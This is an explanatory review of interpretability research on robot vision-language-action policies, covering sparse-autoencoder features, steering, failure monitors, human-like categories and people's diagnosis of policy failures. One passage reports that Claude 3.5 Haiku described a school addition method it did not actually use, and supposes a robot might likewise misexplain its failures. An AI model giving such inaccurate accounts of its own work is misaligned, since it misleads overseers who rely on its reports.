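Depending on the group of tasks, between 15 and 31 OpenVLA features named for decisions, and between 13 and 28 named for states, still fit their names when the robot started from new positions. Single neurons, random directions and an SAE fitted to an untrained copy of the policy produced no names that held, so training must have created the structure that the names describe. But the features whose names held number fewer than 60 of the SAE's 16,384. The researchers checked most concepts at only one or two tokens (patches of the image, words of the instruction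 or parts of the coming action), so the count may miss features at other tokens.

The list for LingBot-VLA, a policy that controls a two-armed robot, had 74 concepts. Of these, 37 to 39 were matched to features when the robot lifted a pot, but only 16 to 23 when it pressed a bell.

An object tends to appear in the same place throughout training, so a feature named for the object might track the place instead. Ahmed and colleagues checked this for features that respond to image patches, using scenes where they had moved the objects by up to about 12 cm. When π0.5's "basket" feature fired, the patch showed the basket 92 per cent of the time. Guessing from the patch's position in the image would have been right 9 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the feature responds to the basket's appearance, though it doesn't show that the arm uses the feature to find the basket.

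### Does the arm do what the name predicts?

Steering changes a single feature, so it tests a feature's name more directly than the activation injection Grant and colleagues used, which overwrites whole layers. Ahmed and colleagues set a feature to 1.5 times its highest recorded value and let the simulated robot run. They ran 14 such tests on OpenVLA, covering seven movements in three groups of tasks. In 12 of them, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25 per cent to at least 92 per cent, while steering other features at the same setting, or steering along a random direction, raised it by no more than eight points. In the other two tests, both for moving down, the share rose from about 35 per cent to 68 and 54 per cent.

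Some of the steered features did not meet the standard for being named. When no feature met it for a given movement, the researchers steered the one that matched best, provided its precision was above one half. They also set the features to values outside their normal range, so the tests show that these features can direct the arm, but not how much they contribute on an ordinary run.

On π0.5, turning up a feature named for a direction made the arm move against that direction. Without steering, 36 per cent of the arm's steps went in the +x direction. Turning up a feature named "+x" reduced this to 6 per cent, while random features gave 48 per cent. Turning up a feature associated with −x, which was too imprecise to be named, raised it to 100 per cent and made the robot fail a task it had always completed.

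To find out why, the researchers calculated which change in internal activity would push the action towards +x. They compared nine named features, covering three decisions, with the change that would produce each named action, and all nine pointed slightly away from it. So did probes trained on labelled examples, so the SAE alone can't be at fault. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the names are right and that π0.5 encodes its decisions in an unusual way. The names correctly describe what the features predict, but a feature can predict a decision without being a means of changing it. A technician who turned up "+x" to move the arm that way would move it in the opposite direction.

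Swann and colleagues also had mixed results. When they turned up the "pre-grasp alignment" feature in three tasks, the arm hovered over the object without picking it up, which fits the name. But many other features with a clear pattern of activity had little effect or an unpredictable one.

### Detecting failures and explaining them

Ahmed and colleagues also used the named features to warn of failures. Their monitor records whether each feature is on, the fraction of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames in which it was on, and how often it has recently switched. A classifier turns these numbers into a failure score. They compared this monitor with one that had access to all the activity in the same layers.

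| π0.5 in simulation | Named features | All activity |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (the same measure as AUC) | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Failures caught | 99% | 95% |
| Successful runs with a false alarm | 3% | 6% |
| Median delay after the failure began | 10 steps | 25 steps |

The difference in AUROC is within the margin of error, so the named features lose little of the information that separates failures from successes. On a physical robot, neither monitor was reliably better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.74. The researchers say this is because the operator stopped failing runs after about two seconds, which left little of each failure to detect.

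None of this tests whether the names are accurate, because the classifier's only input is the activity. Shuffling the labels so that "bowl grasped" became "arm moving up" would not change the AUROC.

The names are useful for explaining to a person what went wrong. After an alarm, the method ranks concepts by how much their features raised the failure score, and a language model turns the record into a short note. In one OpenVLA run with a bowl, the alarm came at step 66. The decision to close the gripper accounted for 30 per cent of the evidence, and no feature for a grasped bowl had activated. According to the resulting note, the policy had repeatedly decided to close the gripper without a lasting grasp.

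Most notes gave the wrong type of failure. On OpenVLA, they were right in 15 of 48 cases. The counts for the three groups of tasks were 2 of 19, 9 of 14 and 4 of 15. A mechanical rule applied to the same record was right in 16 cases, and the language model's answers about the grasp and the motion matched the record 85 to 89 per cent of the time, so the language model is not the main problem. Ahmed and colleagues trace the limit to the list of concepts, which lacks the task phases that would distinguish the failures.

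A longer list might not be enough for π0.5, where the failure type was correct for a third of the detected failures. The researchers found that the model's action expert does not represent the relevant phases in a form that a simple probe can read. On the physical robot, features for holding a lid also fired briefly in runs where the robot never grasped it, so failures to pick up the lid were confused in the notes with failures to put it down.

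The notes also report that the policy did not represent a concept, such as "bowl grasped", when no feature for it activates. But given the low recall floor, the policy may have represented the concept in activity that no named feature covers.

### Features tied to particular episodes

Swann and colleagues were much more pessimistic about how general these features are. They sorted features into "general" features, which respond to an event such as a grasp in many episodes, and "memorised" features, which respond to a particular episode or scene. The table gives totals across the layers they examined. DROID is a large collection of demonstrations from real rooms and is far more varied than the simulated LIBERO tasks.

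| Policy and training data | Features | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

Memorised features can still be easy to describe, so most of the sampled features could be interpretable even though so few were general. One feature in the DROID model responds most strongly when the robot grasps chess pieces in a particular office. A researcher with the training videos can describe it exactly, but a robot's owner has never seen that office and would not mention it when explaining a failure.

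The percentages depend on a classifier that Swann and colleagues fitted to 30 features they had labelled by hand. For DROID, it estimates the probability that a feature is general as

P(general) = σ(−1.78 + 0.74o + 2.36c + 0.35a − 1.04r)

Here σ converts any number to a probability. For each feature, o is how many times it switches on per episode in which it appears, c is the share of episodes in which it appears, a is its average peak strength and r is the share of the episode it stays on for each time it switches on. One feature responds when the robot grasps a lid, whether the lid is metal, glass, paper or plastic. Its values are o = 1.00, c = 0.226, a = 0.065 and r = 0.990, so the sum is −1.51 and the probability is 0.18. The classifier labels it memorised, although "lid" would be a good name for it.

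Swann and colleagues give this example themselves and say that they probably undercount general features. The LIBERO version is even stricter. With its coefficients, a feature that switched on once in every episode would score only about 0.38, before small adjustments for strength and duration. The comparison between data sets is more trustworthy than the percentages, and it suggests that varied training produces more general features.

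Ahmed and colleagues blame the method for the gloomy result. The two groups differ at almost every step.

| | Swann and colleagues | Ahmed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the SAE receives | The average of all tokens at each moment | Each token separately |
| Number of features | At most the width of the layer | Four times the width of the layer |
| Source of the name | A person inspecting episodes | A rule and a fixed list |
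| What counts as success | Activity in many episodes, in repeated bursts | A precise match with a listed concept in new episodes |

Averaging mixes the word "mug", the image patch that shows the mug and the patches that show the counter, so it could well hide features that respond to only one of them. But when Swann and colleagues kept the words separate and averaged only the patches within each image, the features became harder to interpret, and fewer than ten per layer seemed general.

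The disagreement is also smaller than it looks. Ahmed and colleagues' named features make up less than 0.4 per cent of their OpenVLA SAE, and Swann and colleagues' general features make up about 0.4 per cent of theirs. Neither figure measures how much of the policy people can name, because the rule leaves a general feature unnamed if its concept is missing from the list, and because a few features may control most of what the arm does.

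### Looking for important features first

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, searched for features that affect the robot's performance before trying to interpret them. They reduced each path of the robot's hand to a few key points, such as where it stops to grasp, and grouped similar points from different runs into events. They then ranked features by how sharply their activity changed at those events, set the top ones to zero one at a time, and counted how often the robot still succeeded.

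| Part of the policy | No change | Feature that changes at events | Feature most active overall | Random feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68% | 49% | 64% | 69% |
| π0.5, vision and language part, layer 5 | 97% | 96% | 97% | 96% |
| π0.5, action expert, layer 11 | 96% | 0% | 0% | 88% |

In OpenVLA, a change in a feature's activity at an event was a better guide to its importance than high activity. In π0.5's action expert, removing almost any highly ranked feature made the robot fail, so we can infer little from a failure about what the removed feature means.

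The features also weren't specific to one task. On OpenVLA, removing a feature chosen for an event in one task lowered success by 18 points in that task and by 17 in another. Jin and colleagues think many of these features serve movements common to several tasks, such as reaching and grasping. This is consistent with Swann and colleagues' finding that only a minority of features are general, because a ranking that picks out recurring events would tend to select those features.

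Another experiment shows how easily a steering result could suggest the wrong name for a feature. Amplifying one feature by half made π0.5 lift a bowl about 0.9 cm higher on its way to a stove, but this effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the instruction with one that didn't ask the robot to handle any objects. The first result alone could have suggested the name "lift". Jin and colleagues used an AI model to describe the events in words, but say that what individual features mean "remains unclear".

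### How much behaviour a list of concepts covers

A list of well-named features may still leave out most of what controls a policy. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a way to measure this for classifiers. First they measure how strongly each concept on the list is present in the activity of one layer. They train a small network to rebuild the layer's activity from those measurements alone, then pass the result through the rest of the classifier. The completeness of the list is

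η = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_model − A_chance)

A_concepts is the classifier's best accuracy with the rebuilt activity, A_model is its normal accuracy, and A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing. If a classifier is right 90 per cent of the time normally, 80 per cent with the concepts alone, and 50 per cent by guessing, η is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

Leaving out a single concept can reduce the completeness score to zero, as an example from Yeh and colleagues shows, so a score of 0.75 doesn't mean that three quarters of the concepts are on the list. Suppose a robot in the kitchen drops a mug when either the mug is at the right end or the lamp is on, but not both, and that each is true half the time, independently of the other. Knowing only the mug's position doesn't help predict whether the robot will drop it, so "position" alone has a completeness of 0, while "position" and "lamp" together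 have a completeness of 1.

A high score can also mislead, because it depends on the situations tested. If the policy's activity encodes colour, a list containing only "red" could score 1 in the week when the red mug always stood on the right. Finding out whether the policy uses a listed concept still requires an intervention.

None of the three robot studies reports running a policy on its named features alone. Jin and colleagues came closest by replacing a layer's activity with the SAE's reconstruction of it, which used all the features, named or not. π0.5 still succeeded in at least 95 per cent of runs. OpenVLA's success fell from 68 to 35 per cent at the last layer and to zero at layer 16, where the SAE accounted for 99.9 per cent of the variation in activity. OpenVLA picks each part of a movement from 256 fixed values, so a tiny error can make it pick the wrong one, and the errors build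 up as the robot moves. Even naming every feature well would therefore leave out something that OpenVLA needs.

### Does a network consist of nameable features?

Better SAEs might close such gaps if there is a complete set of features to find, but researchers disagree about whether there is. In the essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, the interpretability researcher Lewis Smith distinguishes the weak claim that some or many of the features a network uses correspond to single directions in its internal activity from the strong claim that all or nearly all of them do. Neither claim implies that a person would recognise what those features mean, which is a further assumption.

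The evidence for the weak claim is good, as Smith accepts. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), features of this kind appear easy to interpret, capture much of the original information, and have helped explain how language models write poems and answer simple questions. Researchers have also proposed that a layer can hold many more features than it has neurons, which would explain why single neurons are so hard to name.

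Smith begins the case against the strong claim by comparing networks to ordinary programs. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which has a clear job but matches nothing in the input or output. A network may contain features like that, and nobody could name them from the pictures that activate them. Some knowledge may not be stored as a feature. A chess program that searches thousands of continuations may choose one move over another without storing the reason anywhere. Smith later wrote that the essay should have been more confident. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) raises the related doubt that a list of active features may omit how they fit together, because most programs organise their data in ways far more intricate than a set of items.

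*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) allows each feature found in a robot policy to be a block of several numbers. A feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can only be more or less active along one direction, but the position of a robot's hand varies in several directions at once. In MolmoAct2, a vision-language-action model, a single block could follow the hand's position, while an SAE split the same range into many separate features, each active in one region.

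The policy may simply represent position, which people have a word for, but someone who inspected one of those SAE features might call it "hand near the far corner" and conclude that the policy had memorised a place. This could explain some of the narrow features that Swann and colleagues found, though nobody has checked.

Blocks were not clearly better than ordinary SAE features for controlling the robot. In one test, the researchers redirected the arm from one object to another by changing the policy's representation of the image. This took about 20 blocks of three numbers each, or about 36 SAE features, but the SAE features reproduced more of the effect (97 per cent, against 85 per cent for blocks).

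There may not be a single correct number of features to name. The essay *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability* describes a hypothetical network in which redness and cubeness account for most of the behaviour and several less important properties also contribute. One person could reasonably count two features and another could count them all, depending on how much of the behaviour each wants to explain.

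How much of a policy needs to be named depends on what an inspector wants to conclude. If a feature tracks the left end of the counter, and steering that feature sends the arm there, the inspector has found a fault and doesn't need names for the policy's other features. To pass the robot as safe because no named feature relates to position, the inspector would need names for everything the policy uses.

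## Do models trained on human language share human categories?

Most of the robot policies described so far began as models trained on images and text. People wrote the text, so these models may have learned people's categories along with their words. If they did, an owner's words are more likely to match a feature inside the policy.

Another argument for shared categories doesn't depend on language. Rosch and colleagues held that properties come in clusters. Animals with feathers usually have wings, for example, and animals with fur usually don't. Treating each cluster as a category helps a learner predict one property from another, so a program that learns from the same world as people should find many of the same categories. The argument is weaker for categories that depend on the human body. Chairs belong together partly because people sit on them in the same way, and that similarity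 is of little use to a program that only sorts photographs.

### Natural abstractions

In 2021, the AI researcher John Wentworth proposed a general version of this idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that a short summary of a physical system is usually enough to predict its effects at a distance, that everyday human concepts are such summaries, and that very different learners will learn roughly the same concepts.

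Let X be the complete state of a mug, down to its molecules, and let Y be something at a distance, such as the image in a camera across the kitchen. A summary f(X) keeps everything about the mug that matters for Y if

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)).

Someone who knows only the summary can predict the image as well as someone who knows the state of every molecule. The summary would include the mug's shape, colour and position, but not how each molecule vibrates.

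In a 2023 review of this work, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner argued that Wentworth's theorems left several of the main claims unproved and that there had been few experiments. Even if the hypothesis is true, a robot's owner can't use it to determine which concept a policy relies on. A mug's position belongs in its summary just as its colour does, so the robot that drops mugs at the right end of the counter is using a property that people understand.

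### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made a similar claim that is easier to measure. They proposed that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what we perceive.

A network turns each picture or sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers. The individual numbers in two networks don't correspond to each other, so Huh and colleagues compared which items each network treats as similar. For each item i, they found its k nearest neighbours in network A and in network B, and calculated the overlap:

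sᵢ = |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

They then averaged sᵢ over all items. To compare an image model with a language model, they used captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Suppose one picture shows a red mug. The image model finds the ten pictures most similar to it, and the language model finds the ten captions most similar to its caption. If three of those captions belong to pictures among the ten, the overlap is 0.3.

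Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models and found that those that could do more tasks were more alike. They also found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it matched the image models. They suggest that the more tasks a model has to do, the fewer representations will work, and that larger models are more likely to find the best one. They also note that models that learn from different senses may never match completely, since touch, for example, conveys an object's shape but not its colour.

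Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that this evidence shows agreement only about broad categories. The original comparison used 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions. In such a small collection, the two models may both pick another car as the nearest neighbour of a car because nothing closer is available. The table shows Koepke and colleagues' results from searching a much larger collection.

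| Pairs in the collection | Overlap of the ten nearest neighbours | Overlap of the single nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

An overlap of 0.135 means that the two models share an average of 1.35 of their ten neighbours, about 14 times as many as expected by chance. In the larger collection they share fewer than one in a hundred. With more candidates, the image model may find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car. The size of the collection doesn't explain the fall by itself, because two image models or two language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. Agreement between text and images also stayed stable when the researchers set the neighbourhood to 1 per cent of the collection, whatever its size.

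Koepke and colleagues had an AI model write captions of up to 500 words for a set of labelled photographs. Agreement between text and image models rose with caption length but stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. It reached 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement between two image models on a measure that gives most weight to broad differences, but only 51 to 58 per cent on a measure of the full ordering of similarities. Within a single category of photographs, the figure for the full ordering was higher, at 77 to 85 per cent, which fits less neatly with the idea that text and image models differ mainly in detail.

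The trend may also be levelling off. Among recent language models, those with better scores on reasoning and knowledge tests no longer match the image model more closely than those with worse scores, although the trend partly continues on two tests of language prediction.

Other critics question the measurements or their interpretation. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for chance agreement. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), this largely removed the trend towards greater similarity in larger models on measures of overall structure, but not of shared neighbours. Koepke and colleagues reply that those neighbourhoods covered about 1 per cent of the collection, so the surviving agreement is again about broad categories. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends the claim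 that models trained on different kinds of data come to resemble each other, but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that the distribution of events in the world isn't itself a representation, so representations couldn't converge on it.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) cautions that similar patterns of activity don't establish what the activity represents. The same doubt applies to the robot features that could represent either a basket or its usual place. The essay suggests studying the tasks for which a model uses its representations.

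The broad agreement that Koepke and colleagues accept may be enough for a model to have something that corresponds to "mug". It gives less reason to expect agreement on details that determine whether a robot can grip the mug, such as its pose or a shift of a few centimetres.

### Which names models use

A more direct test is to have models name pictures, as Rosch's students did. In 2025, researchers ran two open vision-language models, Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo 7B-D, on 28,250 images. The table shows how often each model used the basic-level word.

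| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt to act as an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 60% | 54% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 52% | 49% |

The researchers used 50 per cent as their benchmark for a preference for basic names. With this many images, even 52 per cent is about seven standard errors above the benchmark, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But a model with no preference, choosing evenly among the superordinate, basic and subordinate names, would use the basic one only a third of the time. If the model could write anything, there is no obvious chance rate.

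People are a better comparison. Rosch's students wrote the basic name 99 per cent of the time, so the models' preference looks weak beside theirs. This probably overstates the difference between models and people, because people vary more in how they name things in ordinary photographs.

The researchers likened the drop under expert prompts to the way human experts use more specific names. They published z values (the difference divided by its standard error) of 77 for Llama and 17 for Molmo, but the counts give much smaller values. For Llama, the drop is 6 percentage points and its standard error is about 0.42 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent, so z is about 14. The same calculation for Molmo gives about 7. Both drops are still too large to be luck, but they are modest. The expert prompts also made the models less accurate, so they changed the models' choice of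 words without giving them an expert's knowledge.

Leong and Lake (2024), in *Prompting invokes expert-like downward shifts in multimodal models' conceptual hierarchies*, found a similar shift in GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model that accepts images, but not in the open model LLaVA. When a prompt told GPT-4V to act as an expert, it used more specific names for things in that field. Unexpectedly, a prompt to act as a bird expert also made it use basic-level names for dogs more often than it did without an expert prompt. Leong and Lake conclude that GPT-4V behaves by default like someone with a medium level of expertise rather than a novice, and that a prompt can raise or lower that level.

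These results suggest that the names a model chooses depend partly on the kind of speaker it is imitating. A new prompt could therefore change a robot's description of its own failure from "a mug" to "a glazed espresso mug" without changing how its arm moves.

A model that names objects correctly may still perceive scenes differently from people. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) reports that scientists gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini clinical vision tests. The systems were excellent at recognising objects but bad at comparing line lengths or unfamiliar shapes, tasks that seem much simpler to people.

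### Which things models treat as similar

Researchers can compare categories in more detail by showing people three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. If the pictures show a mug, a bowl and a hammer, people who pick the hammer are treating the mug and the bowl as more alike. For a network, researchers calculate which two pictures have the most similar vectors and count the third as the odd one out.

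In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) compared 4.7 million human choices covering 1,854 objects with 20 million choices from VGG-16, an image classifier trained on photographs in 1,000 labelled categories. For each set of choices, they fitted a short list of properties, or dimensions, that predicted the choices. Each object has a score of zero or more on each dimension, and most scores are close to zero.

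The lists were almost the same length, with 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network, and each captured more than 80 per cent of the variation in similarity. Two raters judged most of the human dimensions to be semantic, meaning they concerned what a thing is or what people know about it. The network had some semantic dimensions too, such as one for food, but more of its dimensions were visual, such as "round" and "green", or a mixture of the two, such as "green and organic". Four other networks showed the same tendency.

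Some visual dimensions, such as "green", are easier to name than many semantic ones, but people may wrongly expect a network to group things by kind when it groups them by appearance. The raters also found the network's dimensions less interpretable overall. VGG-16 wasn't trained on sentences, so these results alone can't show whether training on language would make a model's judgments more like people's.

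In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of models, including some trained with captions. They collected odd-one-out choices from 473 people for three kinds of picture sets. The table shows how often the models matched the most common human answer, before and after the researchers trained them to match human judgments more closely. Guessing would score 33 per cent.

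| Pictures | Before | After | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| From the same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| On both sides of a category boundary | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

Before the extra training, most models were good at finding category boundaries, but the weakest did little better than chance with broadly different things. One network placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. A model can evidently separate categories well without capturing how they relate to each other.

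Some trained models scored higher than the agreement among people, but this doesn't make them more human than people, because the researchers scored them against the majority answer. That answer smooths out individual differences, and a typical person doesn't always agree with it.

They also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Google models trained on both text and images. Both did about as well as the better image models, or slightly better, but substantially worse than the models with the extra training. Learning from a vast amount of human language was not enough for these two models to reproduce human judgments of similarity.

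### What aligning the representations improved

The extra training had two stages. Muttenthaler and colleagues first fitted a linear transformation, x′ = Wx + b, to one image model's vectors x. They chose the matrix W and the offset b so that similarities between the new vectors x′ predicted people's odd-one-out choices and how uncertain they were. The transformed model, which they call the teacher, agreed with the human choices 62 per cent of the time, close to the estimated maximum of 67 per cent.

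The researchers could then run the teacher on as many new sets of pictures as they wanted. To make each set, they grouped photographs by similarity and took two from one group and one from another. They trained other models to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for each possible pair, with a penalty that kept each model from moving too far from its original settings. After this training, pictures from the same basic category tended to move closer together and those from different superordinate categories tended to move further apart, and the lizards ended up near other animals.

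The change also helped with other tasks. When the models classified images after seeing one labelled example of each class, performance improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. All the models improved on tests with new subgroups of the same categories, such as breeds of dog that were absent from training. On a set of photographs chosen because models often misclassify them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. For broadly different pictures, the correlation between the models' uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

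These gains are good evidence that human categories can help a model generalise, but the correct answers in all the tasks were human categories. A robot that has to grip a mug in a new place needs other information too. The training compared pictures of objects and didn't cover where an object stood in a room, so it gives no direct reason to expect a robot to stop using position as a cue. Muttenthaler and colleagues also caution that human judgments contain flaws and contradictions, so matching them perfectly may not always be desirable.

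### Describing a method and using it

A model can have a category and still fail to apply it. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) compared seven language models with versions further trained on images. Each model read a description of a scene and answered questions about it. Some questions used a broader word than the description, such as "animal" where the description mentioned a dog.

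The versions trained on images did better in six of the seven pairs, even though the test contained no pictures. But when Qin and colleagues asked the models directly whether a cat is an animal, both versions did about equally well in most pairs. Categories were also arranged very similarly inside the two versions, with correlations of at least 0.95 within each pair. Qin and colleagues conclude that training on images hardly changed the information about categories in the models, but made them better at using it in a task.

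A model can also describe a method it didn't use. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the answer as about 92. Another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these results give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the standard school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from human-written explanations, but developed its own way of doing the sums during training. Their tracing method relies on an approximate copy of the model, so it may have missed part of the computation. They still found a clear difference between the calculation and the explanation, although the answer was correct and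 the explanation was plausible.

The same could happen with a robot that answers questions. If asked why it dropped a red mug, it might say the glaze was slippery because people often explain dropped mugs that way, even if the mug's position caused the failure. This is a prediction from the arithmetic case, but the robot experiments give some reason to take it seriously. π0.5 encoded the type of instruction it received, yet its movements often depended little on the words.

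## How often do people find the real cause when they correct a policy?

If a robot's own explanation can be wrong, its owner has to watch it to work out why it failed. No known study has measured how often people manage this at home. The closest is *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023), which asked 20 people why simulated agents had failed and tested whether seeing the agent succeed in a slightly different scene helped.

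### From a failure to a correction

Peng and colleagues imagine a robot that learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs in a factory. At home, its owner asks for a glass mug and the robot crashes into the coffee table. The owner might blame the table or the mug's location, but the real cause is the mug's material.

In their method, the user reports the failure and demonstrates the right behaviour once in the same scene. A program then edits the scene, for example by changing a colour or removing an object, and runs the policy in each edited version until its actions match the user's. The matching run is a counterfactual demonstration. In the example, it would show the robot fetching a ceramic mug from the same spot.

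The user compares the two runs and says whether the changed property should matter. A user who wants any mug will say that the material makes no difference. The program then copies the user's demonstration, changing the material in the images but keeping the movements, and trains the policy further on the copies, a step called data augmentation. In an environment with 81 colours, one demonstration can yield a copy for every colour. If the user thinks of the glass object as a cup and not a mug, the material matters, and the program makes no copies.

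The search looks for the smallest edit that works. Write φᵢⱼ(s) for property j of object i in the original scene s, such as the mug's material. The program chooses the edited scene s′ that minimises

Σᵢⱼ 1[φᵢⱼ(s′) ≠ φᵢⱼ(s)], subject to |aₜ′ − aₜʰ| < ε at every step t.

The term 1[…] is 1 for a property that has changed and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the edits. Here aₜ′ is the policy's action in the edited scene, aₜʰ is the person's action in the original scene, and ε is the largest difference allowed between them.

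This condition makes it hard to identify position as the cause. Suppose a robot drops mugs at the right end of the counter, and its owner demonstrates lifting one there. If the program moves the mug to the left, the policy succeeds, but the robot reaches left, whereas the owner reached right. The actions don't match, so the search rejects the true cause. It can identify a property as the cause only if the correct movement stays the same when that property changes, as it usually does for colour. Peng and colleagues put changes of location in a separate class called "other", for which the right answer is that none of the listed properties caused the failure.

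### What people got right

Peng and colleagues first ran a pilot with five people, who saw no counterfactuals. None chose the relevant properties more often than chance. Two chose too many. When the task was to put a flower on a pan, for example, they selected the colours of both objects as well as their shapes, because they weren't sure what might affect the robot. The other three chose too few. When the task was to put an object on a blue pan, they selected the pan's colour but not its shape, because it didn't occur to them that the target could be anything other than a pan. They may have overlooked shape because the word "pan" implies it. The pilot is weak evidence about diagnosis, because these examples concern what the task requires and not what made a policy fail.

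The main study used three simulated environments. In one, an agent moved to a coloured goal, and in another it first had to fetch a key and unlock a door. In the third, VIMA, a robot arm placed one object on another, with 29 possible shapes and 81 possible colours. The 20 participants each worked through 12 tasks, giving 240 responses. Each failure came from a changed property, a new distracting object or something else, such as a new location. If a property had changed, participants had to name both the object and the property to be correct.

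Counterfactual demonstrations significantly improved accuracy in all three environments, most of all in VIMA. Participants also judged whether the policy should ignore the property that the program had changed. In some tasks it should not. For example, if the instruction was to go to the blue object, a run in which the agent reached a red one was useless. Participants rejected such changes 79 per cent of the time. In the other 21 per cent, a working system would have trained the policy to ignore something that mattered.

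Peng and colleagues take the 79 per cent as confirmation that people have preferences that a task description leaves out. But the researchers assigned the goals, so participants only had to compare a proposed change with an instruction. Participants still got about one in five wrong, even though this task is much easier than finding the cause of a failure.

### Weighing the result

The paper calls the experiment between-subject, meaning that different people saw the two conditions, but the procedure suggests that the same people saw both. Participants first watched the failure and answered, and "next" saw a counterfactual and repeated the process. The number of responses fits the between-subject description, since 20 people answering once for each of 12 tasks would give 240 responses, while answering twice would give 480. If the same people answered twice, some of the improvement may come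 from seeing the task a second time. Randomly assigning people to separate groups avoids this problem. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) used random assignment in a study of 70 people, with 33 in a control group and 37 who received explanations of an agent's failures.

Participants also chose from a list of properties, after seeing an example of each type of failure. An owner at home has no such list. Participants in other studies had similar help. In one task in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants looked for the event that changed a driving agent's behaviour and chose from four options, so a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. Only 13 people took part, eight with one tool and five with another, which is too few to estimate a success rate reliably.

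A more basic limitation is that the program found the cause before it showed anyone a counterfactual. The failed and successful runs differed in the property it had identified, so participants only had to spot the difference. When the cause was "other", the lack of a counterfactual was a clue. The result therefore shows that people can recognise a diagnosis, as the earlier research on contrastive explanations would suggest, but it is weaker evidence that they can produce one. The study also had no group that received only a written answer, such as "the colour of the goal", although the program could have provided one.

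The researchers then tested whether better answers led to better policies. For each environment, they augmented the correct property as often as participants had identified it and a random property the rest of the time, rather than training policies on individual participants' answers. Policies improved more at the higher accuracy rate from the counterfactual condition. But people's mistakes are unlikely to be random. If most wrong answers blame colour, most of the wrong corrections will augment colour too, and this experiment did not test the effect of that.

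The environments were also simple. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have applied counterfactual explanations of reinforcement learning only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. VIMA looks more like a real robot task, but its policy chooses whole pick-and-place actions rather than controlling each small movement. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that trying every value of every property may be impractical, and that a real scene could contain far too many objects to list.

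### Looking for a cue that nobody has named

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when people don't know what to look for. They trained image classifiers on pictures in which a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background had been planted as a cue and appeared only with one class. To check whether a classifier relied on the cue, they added it to new pictures and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. They counted a classifier as flawed if it switched more than 85 per cent of the time, and as sound if every cue produced a rate below 10 per cent.

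The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They had told only some of the participants about the possible cues. The table shows the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound, cues unknown | Flawed, cues unknown | Sound, cues known | Flawed, cues known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
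| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of chosen concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When participants didn't know about the cues, no explanation led them to clearly reject the flawed classifier. Saliency maps and concept scores helped somewhat, lowering its rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. The clearest rejection came from participants who knew about the cues and saw concept scores. Concept scores measure how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that someone has already chosen to test, so they can't reveal a cue that nobody has thought of. The ratings don't show whether participants found the cue or distrusted the classifier for some other reason.

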